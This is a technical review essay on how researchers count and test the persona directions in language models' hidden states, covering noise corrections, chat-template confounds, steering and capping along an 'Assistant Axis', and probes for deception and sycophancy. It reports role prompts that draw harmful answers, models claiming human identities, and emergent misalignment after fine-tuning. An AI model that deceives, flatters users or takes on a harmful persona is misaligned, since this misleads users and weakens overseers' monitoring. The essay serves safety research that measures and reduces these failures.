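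In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive this formula with an extra term for brain recordings that capture only some of the neurons. Language models don't need that term, because researchers can record every coordinate.

| True ratio | Measured with 75 vectors | With 275 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
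| 20 | 15.8 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 43 | 73 | 91 |

A small table can thus make a high ratio look low, but it barely affects a low one. Correction would raise the ratios that Qin and colleagues found with 75 roles only from 3.39–8.56 to 3.6–9.7. The formula treats the roles as a random draw, whereas Qin and colleagues chose theirs to cover five levels of social scale. The correction must be larger if a few vectors are much longer than the rest, because those vectors dominate the terms |xᵢ|⁴.

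Chun and colleagues remove the bias by leaving out the terms that pair a vector with itself. They tested this on hidden states from a Llama 3 model that read 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio was far too low, but it still rose and fell at roughly the right layers. Comparisons between layers are therefore safer than absolute values, as long as every layer has the same number of vectors.

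Vera (2026) reports a similar result in *Intention Collapse* for hidden states recorded just before a model answers a test question. Vera recomputed the participation ratio using 25 to 200 questions, and the main differences between prompting methods, such as asking for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning, stayed the same.

Cumulative counts can also depend on sample size. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, counted the directions along which alignment training moves a model's hidden states. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it took 9 directions to cover 95 percent of the shift with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. The count had nearly levelled off, so more prompts of the same kind would probably add little.

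Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, biases the count downward here. It draws new samples of the same size with replacement, so each contains only about 63 percent of the distinct prompts. At the layer where the full sample gave 17 directions, Nakamura's bootstrap samples averaged 14.5.

### How does noise raise the count?

Suppose roles truly differ along four directions, with a variance of 1 along each, in a space of 5,000 dimensions. Each role vector also contains noise, because it averages a limited number of answers. Let the noise have a variance of 0.001 in every dimension. That looks negligible next to 1, but over 5,000 dimensions it adds up to 5, which is more than the roles' own total of 4. The participation ratio becomes

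(4 + 5)² / (4 × 1.001² + 4,996 × 0.001²) ≈ 81/4.01 ≈ 20

With ten times as many answers per role, the noise variance falls to 0.0001 per dimension and the total variance to 4.5, so the ratio is 4.5²/4.00, or about 5. The 70% count would fall even more sharply, from around 100 to 3 or 4 with 275 roles.

Averaging therefore brings the count down towards its true value, so we can't compare counts from single prompts with counts from averages over hundreds of answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* uses one vector from one prompt for each persona, so differences between those vectors reflect the wording of each description as well as the character.

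Lu and colleagues' counts limit how much of the variance in their data can be noise. In Gemma, four components hold 70 percent of the variance. Noise spread over hundreds of directions would add little to those four, so it can't make up much more than 30 percent of the total. The count of 19 for Llama is less secure. If noise made up 25 percent of the variance there, reaching 70 percent of the total would take more than 90 percent of the real variation between roles, including many of its smallest components.

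The filtering may also have added some noise, because it removed different answers for different roles. If the answers removed for one role were mostly to one kind of question, that role's average covers a different mix of subjects from the other roles' averages, so the differences between them partly reflect subject matter.

Splitting each role's answers into two halves lets us remove noise without collecting more data. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be role i's average vectors in the two halves. The squared length |aᵢ|² includes noise, but on average the dot product aᵢ·bᵢ does not, because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other. In the example, averaging aᵢ·bᵢ over many roles gives a total variance of about 4 instead of 9.

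Chun and colleagues build their noise correction from products of this kind, and they warn that it can't remove noise that both halves share. For roles, the two halves should therefore use different questions and differently worded system prompts.

Methods based on nearest neighbours also need care, because noise can inflate their estimates. Chun and colleagues found that one such method, TwoNN, gave a value far above the true one in a simulation with noise. Hollowell used TwoNN to estimate 4.3 dimensions for emotions. Noise could also have raised the 15 to 23 dimensions that Xu and colleagues found for personas, although their second method, which tests for variation that stands out from noise, gave similar results.

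### What would chance produce?

Shuffling role labels shows how large the components would be if roles made no difference. The researcher randomly reassigns the answers to each question among the roles, then averages them into fake role vectors. The shuffle has to happen before averaging because principal component analysis ignores labels, so swapping them on finished role vectors changes nothing.

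At the higher noise level in the example, 275 fake roles made by shuffling would have a participation ratio of about 260, and their largest component would have a variance of about 0.03. The real table has four components with variances near 1 and no others clearly above 0.03. Four components stand out from the shuffled ones at both noise levels, whereas the participation ratio is 20 at the higher level and 5 at the lower.

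This test can show that roles matter, but showing that they use unusually few directions requires a harder comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues made one when studying whether chatbots all produce similar answers. An earlier study had compared pairs of answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median cosine of only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs had a median cosine of at least 0.70, and 20 to 32 percent of them passed the earlier study's threshold for near-identical answers. The earlier study's same-prompt pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

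Many contrasts unrelated to character or safety also have low counts. When Nakamura measured the effect of alignment training on harmful requests, 12 components accounted for 95 percent of the shift in Llama, and 17 did in Gemma. Ordinary contrasts, such as English and French or questions and statements, required between 31 and 37 components to reach the same share. All these counts are tiny compared with the models' 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions.

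Lu and colleagues compared roles with character traits, but not with instructions unrelated to character. A useful comparison would replace the 275 roles with 275 subjects, such as chemistry and gardening, and keep everything else the same. If the subjects also required 4 to 19 components, we could conclude little about personas in particular from the low count.

### What if the list leaves out a kind of character?

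Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles, developed with Claude Sonnet 4, is probably incomplete. They argue that the low count suggests they have at least captured important components of persona space. But we can't tell from the count what the list omits. If every role answers in English, for example, the table contains no variation between languages, however much answering in Chinese would change the hidden states.

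To see how leaving out a group of roles can affect the count, suppose the roles on a list vary along seven directions, with variances 5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. We then add a new group that makes up a fraction f of the longer list. Its mean lies a distance δ from the mean of the other roles, in a direction they don't use. If the group otherwise varies like the rest, it adds a component with variance f(1 − f)δ². The table shows the result for f = 0.1.

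| List of roles | Largest variances | Participation ratio | 70% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 2, 1 | 3.2 | 2 |
| With a new group at distance 6 | 5, 3.24, 2 | 4.2 | 3 |
| With a new group at distance 10 | 9, 5, 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Original without its most theatrical roles | 2, 1, 1 | 5.1 | 4 |

Adding the group at distance 10 changes neither count, although the first component now separates that group from the rest. Two research teams could therefore report the same number of directions even if none of the directions matched. In the last row, removing the theatrical roles reduces the largest variance from 5 to 1. The count rises even though the list is narrower, because no direction dominates any more.

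Random subsets of a list, as used in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, can't reveal this problem, because every subset has the same gaps. A stricter test would omit a whole family of roles, such as supernatural beings, and compute the components from the rest. If those components captured most of the variation within the omitted family, and most of its distance from the other roles, the list would probably generalise to similar characters. Lists from other sources, such as the quiz Geng and colleagues used for their traits, would test for gaps that a single author might leave throughout a list.

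### How chat formatting changed a measured count

Nakamura showed how much formatting can affect a count. The study ran 200 harmful requests through three models before and after alignment training. For each request, it subtracted the original model's hidden state at the last token from the trained model's.

Researchers normally give a trained model its requests in a chat template with marker tokens, but give the original model plain text. The difference between the models' hidden states then combines the effects of training and the template. Giving both models the same template reduced the number of components needed for 95 percent of the shift by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The table gives averages over the layers.

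| Model | Different formats | Same chat template | Same chat template, with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 80 |

(Centring raises the count because it removes an average shift that holds most of the total.)

The chat template can produce a high count without any change in training. Within the trained models alone, the difference between chat format and plain text needed 40 to 60 components. A likely reason is that the hidden states were taken at the last token, which is the same marker in every chat-format prompt but varies across plain requests. The differences therefore include the variation among those last words.

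Matching the template corrected the count but not the leading direction, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. When Nakamura also subtracted the average shift for harmless requests, the similarity rose to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

The problem probably has little effect on the counts of 4, 8 and 19. Those tables compare roles within the same model, so centring removes anything the template adds equally to every role. The problem matters more when researchers compare a prompt with no prompt. Some templates insert a default system prompt if the developer doesn't supply one, so the "empty" run may already contain an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A safer baseline keeps the same layout and replaces the role instruction with a neutral one of equal length.

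For the same reason, comparisons between base and tuned models, such as the one Lu and colleagues made with Gemma, need identical markers in both runs.

### Can a few large coordinates take over?

Most trained transformers have massive activations, which are extreme coordinate values that can make hidden states look almost one-dimensional. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as hundreds or thousands of times the usual size and largely the same regardless of the input.

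Suppose one vector in an uncentred table has squared length M, and the squared lengths of all the others add up to R. The first singular direction must hold at least as much as the direction of that one vector, so its share is at least

M/(M + R)

If one token in 100 has a vector 30 times as long as the others, M is 900 and R is 99, so one direction holds at least 90 percent of the total. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a stronger bound that also accounts for how closely the other vectors align with the large one. If several tokens have very large vectors, the effective rank can't be much higher than the number of those tokens.

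The size of the problem varies between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B grew gradually to between 30 and 40 in the last layers. Models with very large values in their middle layers needed only one or two components there to explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance, while models whose values grew gradually needed hundreds. A difference in the count between two model families could therefore come from a few coordinates rather than from how the models represent roles.

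Role vectors that average only the answer's tokens should mostly avoid this problem, because the largest values usually occur at the very first token of the input. Malik and ElSherief averaged over the whole input, so a difference in length can look like a difference between personas. Suppose the first token has a value of 8,000 on one coordinate and the other tokens have 0. The average is 80 over 100 tokens but about 73 over 110. Adding any ten-token instruction to the 100-token input would therefore lower the average by about 7, and a classifier could use that drop to detect a persona.

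Two remedies are to leave out the first token and to clip the largest coordinates to within a set distance of the average. Even a moderate outlier, such as one coordinate holding 10 percent of the variance, would limit the participation ratio to at most 1/0.1² = 100, though it couldn't by itself explain a ratio of 4.

Researchers can also check whether nearly all of PC1's length lies along one coordinate. If it does, PC1 probably reflects an outlier and not a contrast between roles. They could also repeat the count on models without outliers. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, Park and colleagues avoided the usual outliers in a model with 1.4 billion parameters by training it with a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights.

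### A short protocol

A study that counts directions between roles could cover most of these problems with six steps:

1. Split each role's answers into two halves that use different questions and system prompts, and count only the variance that both halves share.
2. Shuffle the answers among roles before averaging, repeat this many times, and keep the real components that exceed nearly all the shuffled ones.
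3. Repeat the analysis with whole families of roles left out, and with a list from another source.
4. Use the same chat template throughout, and cut all answers to the same number of tokens.
5. Repeat the analysis with the largest coordinates clipped.
6. Report PC1's share, the 70% count and the participation ratio for several numbers of roles.

The first two steps need no new answers, only the ones that a study like that of Lu and colleagues has already collected.

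| Study | Main checks | Question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Traits in place of roles, and a base model that read the same answers | Do the counts hold without whole families of roles? |
| *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* | Random subsets of personas, and a model fine-tuned on secure code | Does the fall in the ratio recur in new training runs? |
| Usama and Chang | Repeated measurements under identical prompts, several thresholds and a second similarity measure | Do other prompts in each category give the same ranking? |
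| Nakamura | Matched templates, 50 to 200 prompts, bootstrapping and unrelated contrasts | How much does the template change the centred count? |
| Vera | 25 to 200 questions, and other estimates of dimension | Do the patterns hold for role prompts? |

Usama and Chang ran more checks than the other studies that compare system prompts, but two of those checks are weaker than they look. One used a second measure, Procrustes distance, which had a correlation of 0.99 with their main measure. Procrustes distance compares two tables after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible, so it ignores rotations, as the main measure does. The agreement between the two measures is therefore not fully independent evidence.

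They also tested whether longer prompts change more layers and found a correlation of 0.40, with a p-value of 0.505. Those values correspond to five data points, one for each category of prompt. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, so the test can't rule out an effect of length.

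## Do the directions with the most variance also control behaviour?

The direction along which roles differ most also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the Assistant, they became more likely to take on other identities. Limiting movement along this direction cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. But a direction's share of the variance doesn't show how much it affects behaviour, and the persona components with less variance are mostly untested. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that understanding those components properly would require steering experiments.

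### Why variance and influence can come apart

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, a and b. Across many role prompts, a has a standard deviation of 10 and b has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the first component holds 99 percent of the variance. Now suppose the model's tendency to speak in character depends on

score = 0.01a + b

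The variation in a adds 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to the variance of the score, while the variation in b adds 1. The direction with 1 percent of the variance in the hidden states therefore accounts for 99 percent of the variance in behaviour.

More generally, let gₖ be the change in the score when the hidden state moves one unit along component k. For small changes, the variance of the score is

Σgₖ²λₖ

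A component can matter because prompts move the hidden state a long way along it (a large λₖ) or because the later layers are sensitive to it (a large gₖ).

Steering measures only the sensitivity, because the researcher chooses how far to push. In the example, pushing a by 100 changes the score as much as pushing b by 1, so a strong enough push can make a weak direction look influential. To find out how much a direction contributes to a real prompt's effect, researchers have to move the hidden state along that direction by the same amount the prompt does.

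*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compared two versions of a model in this way, one from before reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) and one from after. On competition mathematics problems, the original version scored 18.9 percent and the trained version 41.1 percent. The experimenters ran both versions on the same tokens and replaced the values in eight dimensions of one version's hidden states with those from the other.

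| Eight dimensions replaced | Share of the gap lost by the trained version | Share of the gap gained by the original version |
|---|---|---|
| "Think" subspace | 75% | 50% |
| Principal components | 22% | 25% |
| Random directions | −3% | 10% |

The principal components did better than random directions, but much worse than the subspace chosen for its connection with thinking.

*ReSAE* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Pythia-1.4B. It replaced the hidden states at four layers with reconstructions from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. One kind explained less of the variance at every setting but preserved the model's predictions better when each reconstruction started from an unaltered hidden state.

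### Pushing a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues steered their three models by adding a multiple of the Assistant Axis to every token's hidden state at a middle layer. This axis is the default Assistant vector minus the average role vector. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*, because models playing these roles usually still describe themselves as an AI. They then asked the models questions such as "Who are you?"

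Qwen 3 32B was given the role of a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it answered as Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. This steering made all three models take on other identities more often. Qwen mostly claimed to be human, Gemma mostly used nonhuman names, and Llama, which took on other identities most readily, did both about equally often.

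Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. The same direction can therefore affect identity and style, depending on how far the hidden state moves.

The researchers also tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a role prompt designed to make the model answer it. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses. In most cases the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Steering away from the Assistant slightly raised the rate of harmful responses.

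These experiments show that the axis affects behaviour, but the main results don't compare it with random directions of the same length, so they don't show how much of the effect is specific to the axis.

### Limiting movement along the axis

Steering moves every hidden state by the same amount, even if it is already close to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes a hidden state only if it falls below a chosen position on the axis:

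h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the hidden state's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 6, the minimum is 0 and the hidden state stays the same.

They tested several values of τ, based on where the model's responses fell along the axis while it played roles or acted as the Assistant. The 25th percentile worked best. They seem to count percentiles from the Assistant end, because they describe the 25th as roughly the Assistant's average position and elsewhere call the 1st stricter. If so, the limit would raise about three quarters of the responses used to set it.

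The best settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, with little or no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic describes the reduction as roughly half in its summary. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so results may be somewhat worse on new ones.

The limit leaves much of the role prompts' effect in place. The three models gave harmful responses 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time with the role prompts, and 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time on the same questions without them. Cutting the higher rates by 60 percent would still leave harmful responses 26 to 35 percent of the time.

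Position along the axis also predicts harmful behaviour only moderately well. In another experiment, the model received a role prompt and an unrelated question, then a harmful question. The position of the first response correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the second question at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation). Harmful answers very rarely followed responses near the Assistant end, but farther away their rate depended heavily on the particular role.

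The limit worked best well after the middle of the network, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, with a separate axis computed for each layer. The counts of 8 and 19 directions come from the middle layer, so they may not describe the layers where the limit worked best.

### Why PC1 steers well but limits badly

Lu and colleagues repeated these experiments with PC1 in place of the Assistant Axis. Steering had similar effects, except that Qwen claimed human experiences more often and produced nonsense less often at high strengths. As a limit, though, PC1 was less effective against harmful responses in both models. (These runs used different software that lowered benchmark scores by 2 to 3 percent, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the main results.)

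The angle between the two directions could explain this difference. Suppose the Assistant Axis lies halfway between PC1 and a second direction perpendicular to PC1, so its cosine with PC1 is 0.71. An Assistant-like hidden state with coordinates (5, 5) along PC1 and the second direction is at 7.1 on the axis. A hidden state at (5, −5) is at 0, far from the Assistant, but a lower limit of 5 on PC1 wouldn't change it because its PC1 coordinate is already 5.

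Steering along PC1 doesn't have this problem, because a push of 10 still moves the hidden state 7.1 units along the axis, and the researcher can push harder if needed. A direction can therefore be good for steering even if it misses many of the ways a model can leave its usual character.

### Do random directions have the same effect?

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and included random controls. The model first wrote responses under a neutral system prompt. It then processed each response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The response's words were identical both times, so the difference in hidden states had to come from the description. Nadaf used the leading directions of these differences as a persona subspace.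 About 82 percent of this subspace lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style.

Adding a vector from the persona subspace to the model's hidden states made more of the model's answers misaligned as the strength increased, up to 45.4 percent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. This cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5 percent. The share still fell to zero when Nadaf first excluded the part of the persona subspace along the Assistant direction. Other persona directions can therefore have a large effect on misalignment, even if they hold less variance.

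The removal experiment has two weaknesses. Removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have made the model unable to learn any bad character. And the random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but not the same variance. On average, even eight random dimensions out of 5,120 hold only 0.16 percent of the variance, so removing them changes the hidden states very little. A fairer control would remove a subspace unrelated to personas that holds as much variance as the persona subspace.

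The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only while an already fine-tuned model was answering, misalignment fell by 36 percent. The model may have used other directions by then, or the removal may have been less effective at that stage.

### Can a few persona components improve a monitor?

Monitoring a model requires directions that indicate how it is behaving, even if moving its hidden states along them would not change that behaviour. Mahadik and Skapars tested whether persona components can help a classifier recognise deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in new settings.

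They used ten datasets, five for each behaviour. They averaged Llama 3.2-3B's hidden states at layer 14 over the tokens of each answer, then trained a linear classifier on one dataset and tested it on the others. One version of the classifier used the full average hidden state, and another used only its positions along the first three persona components.

The training sets had between 84 and 599 examples, while the hidden states have thousands of coordinates. A classifier that can use all the coordinates can easily learn clues, such as topic or format, that work on only one dataset. A classifier limited to three coordinates is much less able to do this.

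Restricting the classifier to the persona components improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, especially where the unrestricted classifier had done badly. Transfer got worse for some pairs where it had already worked well, and some classifiers did worse on new examples from their own training dataset. We would expect this if the restriction keeps a more general signal and discards clues that are useful only within one dataset.

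The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Transfer was good within each group but poor between them, and the persona components helped most with transfer between groups. Components built from both deceptive and sycophantic personas also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy.

Position along PC1 was a useful score on the unseen datasets even without any training, and later components were less reliable. Here, the direction with the most variance was also among the most useful. But Mahadik and Skapars had built their lists of personas around these behaviours, and PC1 from a list of bards and accountants might reveal little about deception.

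They also compared the persona components with random subspaces and with components computed from the datasets themselves. They plot the results but give no scores in the text. Some captions name PC1 or PC3 where the text describes the first three components, so it isn't clear how many each result used. For the separate behaviours, the random subspace had only one dimension. A fair control would use three random directions, because reducing the data to any three coordinates could help a classifier trained on so few examples.

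Mahadik and Skapars report that their findings held in Llama 3-8B, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the components there came from that model's own answers or the 3B model's. Some of the sycophancy test sets had as few as 22 examples.

### When random directions predict just as well

Herrmann and colleagues found that a classifier using their eight reasoning-persona directions was not clearly better than one using eight random directions at predicting whether a model's final answer was correct. They tracked the hidden states of four models along these directions as the models answered multiple-choice questions. Both classifiers used features such as the average position in each part of the answer.

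Mahadik and Skapars measured deception and sycophancy, which are close to the contrasts they built into their personas. Herrmann and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, and a planner or a verifier can reach either a right or a wrong answer. They also trained and tested on questions from the same benchmark, so they didn't measure transfer to new kinds of data, where Mahadik and Skapars found the largest gains.

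Random directions can also predict behaviour as well as persona directions do and still be useless for steering. A hidden state's position along a random direction mixes all the principal components, on average in proportion to their shares of the variance. If PC1 holds half the variance in the hidden states, about half the variation along a random direction comes from PC1. But adding a random vector of length 1 in a space of several thousand dimensions typically moves the hidden state only about 0.01 along PC1.

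Herrmann and colleagues also used their most predictive features to choose which persona to strengthen or weaken in each paragraph. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 64.1 percent in Qwen2.5-14B, from 62.3 to 64.5 percent in DeepSeek-R1-Distill and from 44.4 to 48.8 percent in Llama-3.1-Nemotron. It fell from 53.0 to 38.5 percent in Phi-4-reasoning. Each model answered 504 questions, so the smallest gain, in Qwen2.5-14B, was about four more correct answers, and Phi-4-reasoning gave about 73 fewer.

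### How much behaviour would the first k components restore?

The most direct test would rebuild a prompt's effect one component at a time. Let s be the average activation shift for a role prompt, m the average shift over many roles, and u₁, u₂ and so on the principal components. The version of the shift that uses the first k components is

sₖ = m + Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ ((s − m)·uⱼ)uⱼ

The researcher would remove the role prompt, add sₖ to the hidden states, and measure the behaviour bₖ. The share of the prompt's effect that returns is

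recovery(k) = (bₖ − b_without) / (b_with − b_without)

*How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) uses this ratio to measure how much of a role prompt's effect returns after inserting hidden states from a run with one role into a run with another. The behaviour measured is how strongly the model prefers "Yes" to "No" when "Yes" is the right answer. But the study inserts the outputs of whole parts of the model, such as attention heads, and doesn't vary the number of directions.

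Recovery can rise above 100 percent, then fall back to it as more components are added. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) notes that inserting a few directions can work better than inserting the complete hidden state. For example, if the first three components raise a score by 2 and the others lower it by 0.5, the complete shift raises it by 1.5, and the first three recover 133 percent of its effect.

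No study of persona prompts seems to have published how recovery changes as k increases. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for instructions that conflict with a system prompt. Inserting eight principal components restored the assigned role in 81.0 percent of trials, compared with 90.5 percent for the full hidden state.

In their patching experiments with worked examples, Tang and colleagues chose 73 dimensions for their relationship to the correct answers rather than their variance, so the results don't show how patching the leading principal components would affect behaviour.

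Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, varied the kind of change they made to the hidden states instead of the number of components. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" From the hidden states at the last input token, they learned a rule for turning the first prompt's states into the second's. They then applied the rule at one layer to the states for new texts or images and checked whether the model answered the second question.

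The simplest rule, which added the same vector to every hidden state, explained more of the variance than any later refinement added, and it improved the answers. More flexible rules, which could also rotate, stretch or mix directions, explained relatively little extra variance but brought behaviour closer to that under the second prompt.

Adding the same vector to every story can't bring the joyful stories closer together or move them away from the sad ones, which may be why one vector isn't enough for a question about emotion. One vector could work better for a pirate prompt, because the model should talk like a pirate whatever the user asks. Cheng and Kriegeskorte didn't test personas.

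Measuring recovery at different values of k would show whether the counts of 4, 8 and 19 matter for behaviour. If three components restored nearly all the behaviour in Llama, 19 would overstate the number of directions a developer needs to control. If recovery kept rising well beyond 19, the small components left out of the 70% count would also matter. The number needed might also depend on the behaviour, since the first component might be enough to restore a pirate's vocabulary but not knowledge of sailing, which might need many more.

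The components should come from roles other than the one being tested, because a role that helped define them is easier to rebuild. The test should also include unfamiliar kinds of role. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* found that small transformers used a subspace for new tasks that was nearly perpendicular to the one they used for tasks from training. If roles behave similarly, components from common professions could miss the directions that matter for a new kind of character.

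Even the complete shift may not restore the prompt's full effect. Stolfo and colleagues replaced written formatting instructions with average shifts, leaving out no components, and recovered only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions' effect. Researchers would therefore need to compare each sₖ with both the complete shift s and the original prompt, to separate the effect of dropping components from the limits of using one fixed vector.
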